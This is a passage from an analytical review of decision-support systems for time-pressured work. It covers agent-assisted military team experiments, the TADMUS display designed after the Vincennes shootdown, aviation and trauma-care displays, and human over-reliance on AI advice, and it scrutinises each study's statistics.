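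Fan and Yen treat each person and their agent as a pair. An overloaded pair normally ignores every message it receives, while a moderately loaded pair processes a random half. Random selection is a crude way to save attention, because the pair is as likely to miss an urgent warning as a routine update. Weighing each message's value as well, as the CAST rule does, could help a moderately loaded pair process the most important half. A later article, *Modeling cognitive loads for evolving shared mental models in human-agent collaboration*, reports that the load models were effective in an experiment.

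### The 2005 team experiment

Fan and colleagues compared human teams with agent-supported teams in the simulated defence of an airport and a supply route. They had also used this simulation to test whether R-CAST changed its plans. Six teams had three people each, and the other six had one person and three agents each. The participants were all graduate students at Pennsylvania State University.

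| Role | Human team | Agent-supported team |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence: identify units with a drone | Person | Agent |
| Operations: attack enemies with a tank | Person | Agent, with a person reporting movement patterns |
| Logistics: deliver supplies by truck | Person | Agent |

The roles depended heavily on shared information. A human intelligence officer had to move the drone to an approaching unit, open a window to identify it and use another to send the result. Until then, the other two players could not see whether the unit was an enemy or neutral. The tank was heavily penalized if it attacked an unidentified unit, and the truck was destroyed if it came within range of an enemy.

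Every team played nine scenarios in random order, with the approaching units moving at 20 to 100 percent of their maximum speed. Each scenario contained 48 joint tasks of two units each and lasted 4 to 23 minutes, depending on the speed. A new pair of units arrived about every 29 seconds in the longest runs and every 5 seconds in the shortest. At the fastest pace, a human intelligence officer trying to identify every unit had about two and a half seconds for each.

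At low speeds, both kinds of team destroyed all the enemies. As the speed rose, the human teams' results fell sharply, while the agent-supported teams' results stayed relatively stable. At top speed, the mission was almost impossible for the human teams, but the agent-supported teams still destroyed 36 percent of the enemy units. The overall difference in enemies destroyed was statistically significant (*p* ≤ 0.001).

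The difference in supplies delivered was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.211). If the two kinds of team were equally good at deliveries, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. With only six teams of each kind, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate advantage, so the result doesn't rule out that the agents helped with deliveries. Fan and colleagues don't say whether they treated a team's nine runs as separate results. If they did, the evidence about enemies destroyed would look stronger than it is, because runs by the same team tend to resemble one another.

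The agent-supported teams performed much like one another, which is unsurprising because their logistics agents were all copies of the same software. The human teams varied widely. Fan and colleagues suggest that personality explains some of the variation among the human logistics officers, with cautious people performing steadily and impulsive people erratically, but they describe no test of personality.

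The large gap in enemies destroyed is good evidence that this team of agents could do the work faster than three students, but weaker evidence that the agents helped a person decide, because they replaced two of the three people and took over most of the third person's job. The design lets the remaining person override the tank agent, but the experimenters did not allow this, so the person could only report movement patterns, which the agent used as one of the cues for its decision.

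The agents also had little to work out about their teammates' information needs, because those needs hardly changed. The tank and the truck always required the identity of each approaching unit. A simple script that identified every unit and sent the result to both might have produced much of the same advantage, without stored experiences or a shared mental model. The agents also had experiences that the researchers had taken from trial sessions in the same simulator, whereas the students were not experienced officers.

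The researchers could have separated these explanations by giving each of three people an agent as an assistant, or by running the same agents with unrequested messages turned off. According to Yen and colleagues, teams in an earlier experiment did much better when they shared information proactively than when they did not. The 2005 experiment included no such comparison, and Fan and colleagues wrote that its result "may not be conclusive yet".

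It also does not explain why the agent-supported teams missed 64 percent of the enemies at top speed. The tank may have been too slow to reach them, or the person may have reported the patterns too slowly. In the second case, better information sharing among the agents would have helped little, because they would still have been waiting for the person's report.

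## Displays that support the operator's own judgment

In the 2005 experiment, software agents took over most of the team's work and left one person to report movement patterns. A decade earlier, US Navy researchers had tried nearly the opposite division of labour. They built a display that plotted and listed the ship's information about each aircraft, while officers decided what the aircraft was doing and how to respond.

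### The Vincennes and the TADMUS programme

In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's officers had mistaken the airliner for an attacker. They had three minutes and 40 seconds to decide, according to *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996). Five crew members at separate displays reported that the aircraft was descending, but the ship's recordings later showed that it had been climbing.

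The displays showed each aircraft's current altitude as a number but did not show its earlier altitudes. To notice that an aircraft had descended from 14,000 to 10,000 feet in the last minute, an officer had to remember the earlier number and compare it with the current one, while also following several other aircraft. Hutchins and colleagues blame the error partly on this missing history. But poor memory alone does not easily explain why five people made the same mistake. One official investigation also pointed to stress, task fixation and unconscious distortion of data. A person who expects an attack could misread a line showing past altitudes, too.

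The commander of the frigate USS Stark had made the opposite error the year before. He held his fire because he did not think an approaching aircraft was a threat, and members of his crew died in the attack that followed. The navy responded to the Stark and Vincennes disasters with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. A display that only made officers quicker or slower to shoot would have prevented one of these disasters but risked more like the other.

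The researchers began by watching six pairs of experienced officers work through simulated scenarios on existing displays. Each pair was a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, who share combat decisions. The officers confused track 7003 with track 7033, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and stuck to their first assessment of a threat whatever they learned later. Most of the recorded errors were omissions, such as failing to take a defensive measure that the rules required.

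### Supporting decisions without automating them

Morrison and colleagues required their system to support decisions without automating them, and not to filter the data or process them extensively. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison explain the reasoning in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* by distinguishing command displays, which tell the user what to do, from status displays, which show what is known about the situation. An officer who sees only the instruction to fire has to work backwards to the facts that would justify it. Officers who tried early versions wanted to see the raw data before deciding to attack anything.

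The prototype partly departed from the rule by doing some of the recognising itself. It labelled each contact as a threat or a non-threat, ranked contacts by priority and prompted officers about their next action. However, it showed the grounds for its assessment and left the decision to fire with the officers. They later asked to be able to override its priorities and threat assessments.

### One aircraft on the display

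Suppose an unidentified aircraft is flying towards the ship. The track history module plots the aircraft's altitude against its distance from the ship, so a descent appears as a falling line. The plot also marks the area from which the aircraft could release a weapon and the area that the ship's own weapons cover. The plot helps with feature matching because an experienced officer can compare the shape of the flight path with those of attacks and routine flights he has seen.

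A response timeline, which the designers called the response manager, appears below the plot. It shows each planned action as a bar on the same distance scale, running from the earliest to the latest point at which the action would work. A pointer follows the aircraft along the scale, and colours distinguish completed actions from those still to do. If the bar for a radio warning runs from 50 to 20 nautical miles, the officer has three minutes and 45 seconds to give the warning. If the aircraft speeds up to 600 knots, he has only three minutes, although the bar is the same length. He therefore also needs to watch the speed, which the module displays.

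The timeline helps the officer remember a course of action, but the action is right only if he has read the situation correctly. When the evidence conflicts, he can turn to a module called the basis for assessment, which helps with story building. For this aircraft, it might contain:

| Type of entry | Assessment: threat |
|---|---|
| Evidence for | Flying towards the ship; no reply to radio warnings |
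| Evidence against | Climbing; inside a civilian air corridor |
| Unknown | Type of aircraft |
| Assumptions | It carries a weapon; its radio can receive the warnings |

The officer can use the assumptions to decide what to check next. For example, he could send a friendly aircraft to see whether the unidentified contact is armed. He can also look at the same evidence under a different assessment, which should make it harder to ignore anything that does not fit the first.

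The module only compares conclusions that its designers defined in advance. It would have shown the cruiser captain who held his fire in 1988 the evidence for and against a threat, but he would still have had to think of harassment as an explanation himself.

Two other modules did more of the officer's work. One listed the contacts in order of priority, with recent alerts, so that an officer absorbed in one aircraft would not forget the rest. The other compared eight properties of a contact with the usual values for threats and non-threats, and used coloured squares to show which properties matched. It was the module closest to R-CAST's method of counting satisfied cues.

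### The experiment with eight teams

Morrison and colleagues tested an early version of the display with eight expert teams in a simulator. Each team ran two scenarios with the display beside its usual equipment and two with the usual equipment alone. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions in which many contacts, some highly ambiguous, appeared within a short time.

At set moments, the researchers asked each team which contacts mattered most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Teams with the display identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through the scenario, but not late. By then the dangerous contacts may have been obvious even without the display. The early advantage matters because a team that recognises a threat sooner has more ways to respond.

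The teams also took significantly more of the required defensive actions against imminent threats when they had the display. It made little difference to how many warnings they gave or how likely they were to illuminate an aircraft with radar, which a pilot may take as a sign that the ship is about to fire. Several experts argued that officers with a clear picture might reasonably hold back from such provocative steps. That would explain a drop in warnings, but the number hardly changed, so it is little evidence of whether the officers understood the situation better.

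The published results do not include how often teams attacked civilian or friendly aircraft, the kind of error made on the Vincennes. The officers rated the basis for assessment module highly as a way to avoid such mistakes, but their ratings are opinions and do not measure what they did with it.

The display also reduced how often team members had to share sensor data aloud. This difference was barely significant, with *t* = 2.16 on 15 degrees of freedom against the usual threshold of 2.13. Fifteen degrees of freedom imply 16 paired observations, but there were only eight teams. If the researchers had first averaged each team's results, the threshold would have been 2.36, and a *t* of 2.16 would not have been significant. With so few teams, the other significant results could also depend on such analysis choices.

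Observers checked once a minute whether the officers were attending to the display, and in 66 percent of the checks they were. The officers rated the display an average of 5.97 out of 7 for usefulness and 4.16 out of 5 for ease of use. They mostly used the modules meant for quick decisions, including the track history and the response timeline. They also valued the basis for assessment when the data were ambiguous and they had time to read the module.

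Officers disliked the module that compared contacts with threat templates and did not use it as the designers had intended, so the next version left it out. Hutchins and colleagues report that officers did like one of its features, which let them point at a square to see which radar an aircraft was using and which missile usually went with it, without asking a specialist. They may have wanted the data more than the comparison, although a poor layout could also explain why they disliked the module.

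Morrison and colleagues could not test the modules separately, so it is unclear which ones helped. The tested display also had no link to the ship's map, and teams asked as many questions as before about where contacts were. The next version included a map. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (Johnston, Paris and Smith, 1999) described plans to compare eight six-person teams that had both the display and special training with eight that had neither. This comparison could show whether the combination worked, but not how much of the benefit came from the display.

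### Drawing a commander's attention to a missed change

Emergency services still make little use of decision support during incidents. Kern and colleagues think one reason is that many systems supply large amounts of raw data on the assumption that commanders will analyse it step by step. Their project, EMERDEC, uses simulated incidents, eye tracking and heart-rate sensors to find out how commanders decide in the first minutes of an incident, before anyone designs a display for them.

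The kind of help that suits ambulance crews depends on how they decide. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026) reports interviews with 25 emergency medical clinicians and concludes that they decide by recognition, as Klein's fire commanders did. Yet one clinician warned that instinct leads to mistakes, and described forming a first impression and then following protocol. That protocol may be unwritten, like that of Klein's fire chief. If a crew works from a written protocol, something like the navy's response timeline could help them keep track of the steps. If the first impression settles most of the decision, they may need more help seeing the patient's condition clearly.

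A recent military display helps with an even earlier step, noticing that something has changed. In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) had 25 military students protect a convoy with three simulated drones while watching several large screens. An eye tracker recorded where each student was looking on the main map screen. When a drone was destroyed or the convoy entered a missile's range, the screen showed a message, a change of colour or a blinking box only if the student had not looked at the relevant area within three seconds. The display never recommended an action.

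Students performed significantly better with the cues, although 88 percent of them said later that they had not noticed any. This suggests that a display can redirect attention without being much of a distraction. Eye tracking also gives software some of the information about its human partner that R-CAST lacked, since the system can detect that an operator has not looked at a warning. But a commander can look at a symbol without taking in what it means, and the system would then give no cue. The researchers also had to discard two students' results from the sessions with cues because they could not calibrate the eye tracker.

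### Continuous hints for airline pilots

Pilots prepare for emergencies by keeping track of where they could land. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) built a system that supports this habit during normal flight. It lists the surrounding airports and highlights possible problems, such as a wet runway or a strong crosswind. In an emergency, it adjusts the highlights but does not suggest an airport.

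The researchers divided 32 professional pilots into four groups of eight. One group had these continuous hints, another had recommendations only in an emergency, a third had both, and the last had a plain table of airport data. In the hardest scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. Nearby Hanover looked like a good alternative, but it was running out of room because other flights were heading there too. The system had no data on traffic, so the pilots had to think of this themselves.

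| Support | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Plain table | 1 of 8 |
| Continuous hints | 4 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Hints and recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Only the group with recommendations alone did significantly worse than the group with the plain table. The difference between four pilots and six is weak evidence that hints are safer than recommendations. If the two kinds of support were equally risky, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 30 percent of the time.

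The hints could also mislead pilots. The system marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin, which was a sensible place to land. Pilots who saw the same data in the plain table thought little of it, but many who saw the red found it hard to ignore, even though they knew the runway was safe enough. A designer who chooses what to highlight is already giving the operator some advice.

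Hints saved time when the pilots had prepared for the kind of emergency they faced. After an engine failure, pilots with hints chose an airport 99 seconds sooner on average than those with the plain table. In a medical emergency over the sea, five of the eight pilots with hints alone used a plan they had made beforehand. Pilots with both hints and recommendations decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, but this difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.073). At Hamburg the preparation helped little, because the pilots had planned for a quick landing and now needed an airport that suited the passengers and the airline.

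When the researchers asked about the system's greatest benefit, 30 of the 32 pilots mentioned having so much information in one place, which even the plain table provided.

*Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* calls this approach process-oriented support. The 2025 paper also allows for recommendations, provided users can still reason from the facts towards a decision. It describes a chatbot that asks experienced investors questions to make them reflect. A pilot with an engine on fire may not have time to answer such questions, though an investor usually does.

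### How much evidence people require

Two displays can produce equally accurate decisions but different kinds of error. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, separate these effects with signal detection theory. Applied to air defence, *H* would be the share of attacking aircraft that an officer correctly identifies, and *F* the share of harmless aircraft that he mistakes for attackers. The theory then gives two measures:

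*d*′ = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)]

Z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A higher *d*′ means that the officer is better at telling the two kinds of aircraft apart. A lower *c* means that he needs less evidence before he calls one an attacker. Here are two invented officers who see equal numbers of each kind:

| | Attackers identified | Harmless aircraft mistaken for attackers | *d*′ | *c* | Correct overall |
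|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 | 69% |
| Officer B | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 | 67% |

Their overall scores are almost the same, but officer B is less likely to repeat the mistake made on the Stark and more likely to repeat the one made on the Vincennes. A test that measured only accuracy would not show this difference.

Benk and Miller asked 290 members of the public to judge whether a theme was present in word puzzles. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the types of support. People who received a plain recommendation had a *c* value 0.19 lower than people without help, so they accepted a theme on less evidence. The difference was 0.09 and not statistically significant for people who could explore the evidence but received no recommendation.

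A lower threshold is not always worse. The unaided participants were very cautious, with a *c* of about 1.16, and the recommendations moved people slightly towards the neutral value of 0. On a ship, the better threshold would depend on how many of the approaching aircraft were likely to be hostile and how harmful each kind of error would be.

Exploring the evidence also took longer, an average of 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 seconds for people who got a plain recommendation. An extra 20 seconds matters little in a word puzzle, but it is about a tenth of the time the officers on the Vincennes had.

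### Information alone in the trauma room

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested information displays on experts under a time limit. They asked 35 trauma care providers, most of them doctors, whether injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Participants heard each case as a spoken report of about a minute and a half, then had 30 seconds to finish answering. For some cases, they had no computer support. For others, a display collected the findings as the speaker gave them, highlighted abnormal ones and showed whether vital signs were changing. For the rest, the display also gave recommendations at the end.

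The information display alone did not significantly improve the decisions. The odds of a correct answer were 1.26 times as high as without support (95 percent confidence interval 0.79 to 1.98). If the doctors would have been right 55 percent of the time without help, that interval corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 49 to 71 percent with the display, which is compatible with a slight harm or a large benefit. The test was also less sensitive than it could have been, because the analysis included only 204 decisions made with information alone, compared with 408 made with both information and recommendations.

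In about half of the decisions, the doctors gave a first answer before they heard the results of the physical examination, when the display still showed little. With the information display, the answers they settled on during the report were right 55 percent of the time, and those they settled on afterwards were right 65 percent. Without support, the figures were 56 and 55 percent. Waiting may have given the doctors time to use the collected findings, but they chose when to answer, so the cases in which they waited may have differed in other ways.

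The version with recommendations did significantly better than no support, with odds of a correct answer 1.80 times as high. It did not do significantly better than information alone (*p* = 0.15).

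## Agents that recommend actions and take over a team role

The doctors in the trauma study got one recommendation per case, after they had heard the facts. An officer in a command post may need advice every few seconds about moving targets, and also depends on a colleague to gather information. In *Human-agent collaboration for time-stressed multicontext decision making*, Fan, McNeese and colleagues (2010) used R-CAST agents to do both. One agent replaced the intelligence officer as a member of the team. Another recommended actions to the operations officer, who could accept or override them. The study compared teams with and without these agents, and is the source of the earlier examples about crowds and the unknown activist.

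### Bombs, crowds and insurgents

The team has ten minutes to protect part of a city from roadside bombs, crowds and insurgents. The intelligence officer reads field reports, looks up missing facts in a database and alerts the operations officer. The operations officer chooses a target, decides which units to send and gives the order, with nine squads and one bomb-disposal team available. Three experts helped Fan and colleagues set the points for each target and the units needed to deal with it:

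| Target | Points | Units needed |
|---|---|---|
| Insurgent of low, medium or high threat | 100, 150 or 200 | 2, 3 or 4 squads |
| Bomb near a key building or a supply route | 60, or 80 if near both | 1 squad and the bomb-disposal team |
| Medium crowd without a hostile activist | 20 | 1 squad |
| Medium crowd with a hostile activist | 40 | 2 squads |
| Large crowd without a hostile activist | 40 | 2 squads |
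| Large crowd with a hostile activist | 50 | 3 squads |

The key buildings are schools, hospitals and religious buildings. Sending units to a bomb that is near neither a key building nor a supply route wastes them, because it earns no points. Any crowd can be worth ten extra points, except a medium one without a hostile activist.

The researchers varied the pressure in two ways. They kept six, nine or twelve targets active at once, with equal numbers of each kind, and replaced each target as soon as it disappeared. They also sent field reports every 15, 10 or 5 seconds. Successive reports often concerned different kinds of target, so more frequent reports also made the officers switch more often between bombs, crowds and insurgents. Combining the three target counts with the three report rates gave nine scenarios.

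The operations officer never has enough squads. If it takes three squads to deal with an insurgent, two for a crowd and one for a bomb, six targets need 12 squads and twelve need 24. The officer therefore has to leave some targets alone, and may have to take squads off one task to start a better one.

### How the agent recommends squads

The agent gave the operations officer four kinds of advice. It coloured each target red, yellow or green to show its priority, and displayed the number of units the target needed. When the officer selected a target, it ticked boxes for the key buildings that the operation might affect. It also recommended particular squads.

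It chose the nearest free squads first. If there were too few, it considered squads already at work on a less important or equally important task. To decide whether squads on task *T* should move to a new target *t*, it calculated

*V*(*t*, *T*) = (value(*t*) / Σ(*w*ᵢ × *r*ᵢ)) × (time(*t*) / distance(*t*, *T*))

*r*ᵢ is the number of units of type *i* that the target needs, and *w*ᵢ is the cost of using one of them. The time is the agent's estimate of how long the target will remain, and the distance is measured to the furthest unit on task *T*. The first bracket gives the value per unit of resource, and the second roughly indicates whether the units will arrive in time. The agent scored the squads' current target the same way, and recommended a move only if the new score was more than δ times the current one.

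For example, suppose one squad is free and three are on their way to a large crowd with a hostile activist. The officer then learns of a high-threat insurgent, who is worth 200 points and needs four squads. The insurgent should remain for 60 seconds, and the furthest of the three squads is 30 distance units away. The crowd is worth 50 points, should also remain for 60 seconds, and is 10 units from the furthest squad. If every squad has a cost of 1, the scores are equal:

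Insurgent: 200/4 × 60/30 = 100

Crowd: 50/3 × 60/10 = 100

With δ set at 1.2, the insurgent would need to score more than 120, so the squads stay with the crowd. The advice changes if the insurgent remains for more than 72 seconds. At 90 seconds, for example, the score rises to 150 and the agent recommends moving the squads.

Without this margin, small changes in the estimates could send squads back and forth between two targets, and they would spend their time travelling. Fan and colleagues suggest finding a good value of δ through trial runs. The formula also makes squads less likely to abandon a task that is nearly complete. Once the squads are five units from the crowd, with 50 seconds left, the crowd scores 167, and the insurgent would need to score more than 200 to divert them.

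However, the ratio of time to distance isn't a probability. If squads move at half a unit per second, they need 60 seconds to reach the insurgent. If the insurgent will disappear in 50 seconds, the score is still 83, although the squads would arrive too late. An insurgent who will remain for 180 seconds scores twice as much as one who will remain for 90, although the squads could reach either in time. An officer might sensibly go first after the one who will remain for 90 seconds, because the other will still be there later.

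The point values also largely determine the result. Every insurgent is worth 50 points per squad, whatever the threat level. At equal unit costs, a bomb near a building or supply route is worth 30 or 40 points per unit, and a crowd is worth about 17 to 25. The agent will therefore tend to favour insurgents over crowds unless time or distance outweighs the difference.

This part of the agent compares options by a score, which is closer to classical decision theory than to what Klein's fire commanders did. Its advice still came partly from experience. According to their 2006 account, Fan and colleagues based it on watching the human teams and checking their observations with those teams afterwards. The agent in the intelligence role used the RPD model more directly, with one tree of experiences for each kind of target. The experiment tested recognition, fixed rules and a scoring formula together,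 so we can't tell from it how much recognition contributed.

### Ten human teams and ten teams with agents

Ten teams had two people each, and the other ten had two agents and one person, who served as operations officer. The participants were 26 students in the US Army's Reserve Officer Training Corps and four sergeants. Each team played all nine scenarios, which gave 180 runs.

The human teams showed how time stress affects each role. Some intelligence officers queried the database more than necessary when things were quiet and ignored the map when busy. Some kept working on the previous kind of target after the reports had switched to another. Busy operations officers tended to send squads in convenient groups, such as units 1 to 4, instead of the nearest ones.

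Both types of team scored lower as the tempo rose. The average fell from 4.75 to 3.21 and then 2.02 for the human teams, and from 5.73 to 3.86 and then 2.83 for the teams with agents. Over all nine scenarios, the teams with agents scored about 25 percent more (*p* = 0.025), in a test that accounted for the nine runs by each team not being independent. With only ten teams of each type, the size of the advantage is uncertain. The published variances imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 46 percent.

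The advantage was smaller when there were more targets. These figures are averages over the three tempos:

| Active targets | Score, human teams | Score, teams with agents | Insurgents captured, human teams | Insurgents captured, teams with agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.91 | 6.21 | 64.7% | 82.4% |
| 9 | 2.93 | 3.77 | 56.5% | 74.1% |
| 12 | 2.13 | 2.44 | 55.1% | 67.4% |

The gap in scores shrank from 1.30 to 0.84 and then to 0.31, a statistically significant change (*p* = 0.009). But the gap in insurgents captured stayed at about 18 percentage points with six and nine targets, and was still 12 points with twelve.

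The two measures differ partly because of how Fan and colleagues calculated the score. They added the average points for insurgents, bombs and crowds, then divided the sum by the number of targets. The printed formula counts only targets that the team dealt with, which would penalise a team for dealing with more of them. But the scores match the other published results only if the formula counts every target that appeared. If so, about 20 targets appeared in the easiest scenario and about 70 in the hardest, so a team that dealt with the same share of each kind in both would score less than a third as much in the hardest.

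The scores therefore exaggerate both the effect of the faster pace and the loss of the agents' advantage. As the reports came faster, the human teams' score fell by more than half, but the share of insurgents they captured fell from 67 to 49 percent. The share captured by the teams with agents fell from 80 to 67 percent.

Most of the agents' benefit came from capturing insurgents and removing bombs. Averaged over all nine scenarios, the teams with agents captured 75 percent of the insurgents, compared with 59 percent for the human teams, and removed 25 percent of the bombs, compared with 16 percent. They dealt with only slightly more of the crowds, 17 percent compared with 15. The scoring encouraged this, since crowds earned the fewest points per squad. A commander who cared more about keeping crowds apart might not have been satisfied.

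The 2006 account also describes how the teams worked:

| Average per run | Human teams | Teams with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks ordered | 23.7 | 32.5 |
| Times the officer reassigned units | 5.0 | 11.7 |
| Error rate in choosing the nearest units | 0.44 | 0.21 |

The officers with agents gave 37 percent more orders and moved units between tasks more than twice as often. Their lower error rate is less informative, because the agent recommended the nearest units and the researchers counted any other choice as an error. It shows that the officers often took the agent's advice, but not that the nearest units were always the best to send.

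The teams with agents also varied less in every scenario. As in the 2005 experiment, using copies of the same software would reduce variation even if the software gave no useful help. If each person contributed equally to the variation between teams, removing one would divide the standard deviation by √2, or about 1.4. In the published results, the human teams' standard deviation was 1.2 to 2.2 times that of the teams with agents.

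### Missed attention with twelve targets

Fan and colleagues added a secondary task to measure how demanding each scenario was, assuming that an overloaded operations officer would neglect it. When the officer ordered an operation, the screen showed checkboxes for the key buildings nearby. The officer had to tick the right ones, as a real commander should consider whether an operation might affect a school or hospital. The researchers called the error rate on this task the missed-attention rate.

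| Active targets | Human teams | Teams with agents |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| 9 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| 12 | 0.54 | 0.38 |

The teams with agents had a lower miss rate at every level, and the overall difference was significant (*p* < 0.001). However, their miss rate rose as the number of targets increased from nine to twelve, while the human teams' rate fell.

Fan and colleagues believe that the officers relied too much on the agent. The agent ticked the boxes according to the latest field report without accounting for the report's age, and nobody had told the officers this. Officers without an agent had to judge for themselves where a target was going, which largely made up for the delay.

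For example, suppose the agent ticks the box for a school when a crowd is within 15 units of it. In the latest report, a crowd is 20 units away and walking towards the school at 0.8 units per second, so it will come within range in just over six seconds. If the next report arrives ten seconds after the last one, the agent leaves the box blank for almost four seconds when it should be ticked. An officer could tick it in time by watching the crowd on the map, but has no reason to do so if they trust the agent.

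This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Fan and colleagues inferred over-reliance from the error rates and do not report how often the agent ticked the wrong boxes or how often officers corrected them. The pattern at different tempos also does not fit well. If old data caused the errors, they should have increased most when reports were 15 seconds apart. The published table shows the smallest increase there:

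| Time between reports | Human teams, from 9 to 12 targets | Teams with agents, from 9 to 12 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 0.74 to 0.47 | 0.30 to 0.33 |
| 10 seconds | 0.53 to 0.54 | 0.23 to 0.44 |
| 5 seconds | 0.57 to 0.61 | 0.25 to 0.38 |

The human teams' improvement came entirely from the slowest tempo. At the other two tempos, they did slightly worse with twelve targets than with nine, so there is no evidence that they generally compensated better when busier.

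Each figure in this table averages only ten runs, so chance could account for much of the pattern. Judging by the published variances, the overall rise for the teams with agents, from 0.26 to 0.38, would be barely significant on its own (*p* ≈ 0.04), and the fall for the human teams would not be significant (*p* ≈ 0.2). Over-reliance could still have contributed, because an officer with twelve targets and frequent reports has less time to check the boxes. The researchers could have tested this by telling half of the officers about the delay.

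The missed-attention rate also measures different things in the two types of team. It gives some idea of how much attention officers have left when they tick every box themselves, but it depends mainly on the agent's accuracy when an agent has already ticked the boxes. The lower rate in teams with agents is an improvement in the team's output, but it does not show that the officers were thinking more about schools and hospitals, and they may have been thinking about them less.

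### Other differences between the teams

Besides having no advisor, the human teams had screens that left the column for the number of units needed blank and showed no priority colours for targets, so the operations officer had to work out both. The agent could get the number of units from a fixed table once it knew the type of target. A display that filled in the column and coloured the targets might have provided much of the benefit without any stored experience. The airline pilots who most valued having the airport data in one place had a similar need.

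The agents also used the points that determined the teams' scores. In a real command post, nobody can say that a high-threat insurgent is worth exactly four large crowds with hostile activists. The formula would still need such values, and an agent with the wrong ones would be just as fast but would move squads to the wrong places.

The teams also differed in make-up, with all four sergeants in human teams. Fan and colleagues report that the human teams ran first and that the recommendation model drew on what those teams did. According to the later paper, the researchers assigned participants to the two types of team at random, but this is hard to reconcile with the earlier account. The researchers had also seen the human teams' mistakes before they designed the help for the other teams, so the agents' advice suited these particular scenarios.

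Neither of the sergeants' teams had the best results among the human teams. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that the students were a fair substitute for experienced personnel. Two teams are too few to establish that, and the result could also mean that military experience did not help with the task. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about how the agents would help people who already recognise situations well, as the people described by the RPD model do.

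The teams with agents were at a disadvantage because they had one person instead of two. If they had only matched the human teams, they would have done the same work with half the people. The result is therefore good evidence that these agents could increase what one officer achieved in this simulation. It is weaker evidence that the officer made better decisions, because the agents supplied faster intelligence, the required number of units and the choice of squads all at once.

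Some later experiments isolate one of these changes. In a simulated space mission described by Qin (2025), three team members steer a spacecraft together, each with only a partial view. When one member is an AI, it always controls the thrust, so the two humans do the same jobs as they would in an all-human team. *Who/What is My Teammate?* (2021) compares all-human, mixed and all-AI teams. An all-AI team in the command post would have accepted every recommendation automatically. If it had scored as well as the teams with a human operations officer, the officer's judgment would have added nothing to the score.

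### Four types of team

*NDM-Based Cognitive Agents for Supporting Decision-Making Teams*, also published in 2010, comes closer to separating the agents' effects. It compares four types of team, each with a different mix of people and agents in the intelligence and command roles, again varying the tempo and number of targets. An agent that gathered intelligence let its teammate take the latest information into account, but it may also have increased that teammate's mental workload.

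The extra workload makes sense if the agent passes on information faster than a person could. A human intelligence officer who has to read reports on twelve targets will fall behind and send the operations officer fewer alerts. Some information is lost, but the operations officer has more time for each alert. An agent can report every important change as soon as it learns of it. The study also found that people were better than the agent at adapting to what their teammates could handle, so a human intelligence officer might hold back a minor update when a colleague is struggling.

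This gives another possible reason why the teams with agents missed more of the buildings when they had twelve targets. The officers may have been too busy with alerts to check the boxes, even if they did not particularly trust the agent. Warning officers about old data would help if they trusted the agent too much, but could make matters worse if they were overloaded, because they would have more to check.

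The study of four team types also concludes that a person in the command role should not rely too much on the agent advising them. This agrees with the other 2010 paper, but the two studies are not fully independent evidence because both used R-CAST and simulated command posts.

Evidence from other laboratories is less favourable to mixed teams. By 2020, most experiments comparing all-human teams with teams that included an agent had found that the all-human teams did better. In several of them, a pilot, a navigator and a photographer operated a simulated drone. The all-human teams volunteered more updates and had to repeat fewer requests for information, which may explain part of their advantage. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 104 studies published from 2015 to 2025 and describes the evidence on human-AI teams as still scattered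 across fields and research traditions.

The intelligence role in the command post suited an agent unusually well because it consisted largely of reading reports, querying one database and sending alerts by fixed rules, which software can do quickly. The drone crews had to keep exchanging information about each target, such as its altitude and speed limits and whether its photograph was good enough, so a teammate that communicated poorly could delay the whole crew.

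## When operators accept wrong advice

In the command-post experiment, officers may have overlooked schools and hospitals because they trusted an agent that was using old reports. Over-reliance means accepting an agent's advice or action when it is wrong and the operator could have corrected it. Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring advice that is right.

A test can mislead if it measures only how often operators accept wrong advice, or only how often they reject correct advice. Suppose an agent is right in 90 cases out of 100, and the operator would be right in 80 without it. An operator who rejects all the advice never accepts a wrong recommendation but gets only 80 cases right, while one who accepts all of it gets 90 right but accepts all ten wrong recommendations. To do better than 90, the operator has to catch some of the agent's mistakes without rejecting much good advice, and checking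 the advice takes time.

### Less time to check

People often start from the first suggestion they get and adjust away from it, which takes effort. Psychologists call the pull of that starting point anchoring. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) argue that an AI's recommendation works as an anchor, and that hurried people stop adjusting too soon. Stress also narrows attention, so an operator may never look at the cues that contradict the advice. *From 911 to Hospital* cites a simulated cardiac emergency in which paramedics under high stress still performed well-rehearsed checklist actions, but communicated worse and remembered less of the case. Someone in that state could follow an agent's instructions correctly without noticing that they did not suit the patient.

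Anchoring also affects experts who judge by eye. For *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimate beside each image. They had a time limit for half of the images on both occasions. A common measure of an adviser's influence is the weight of advice:

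*W* = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

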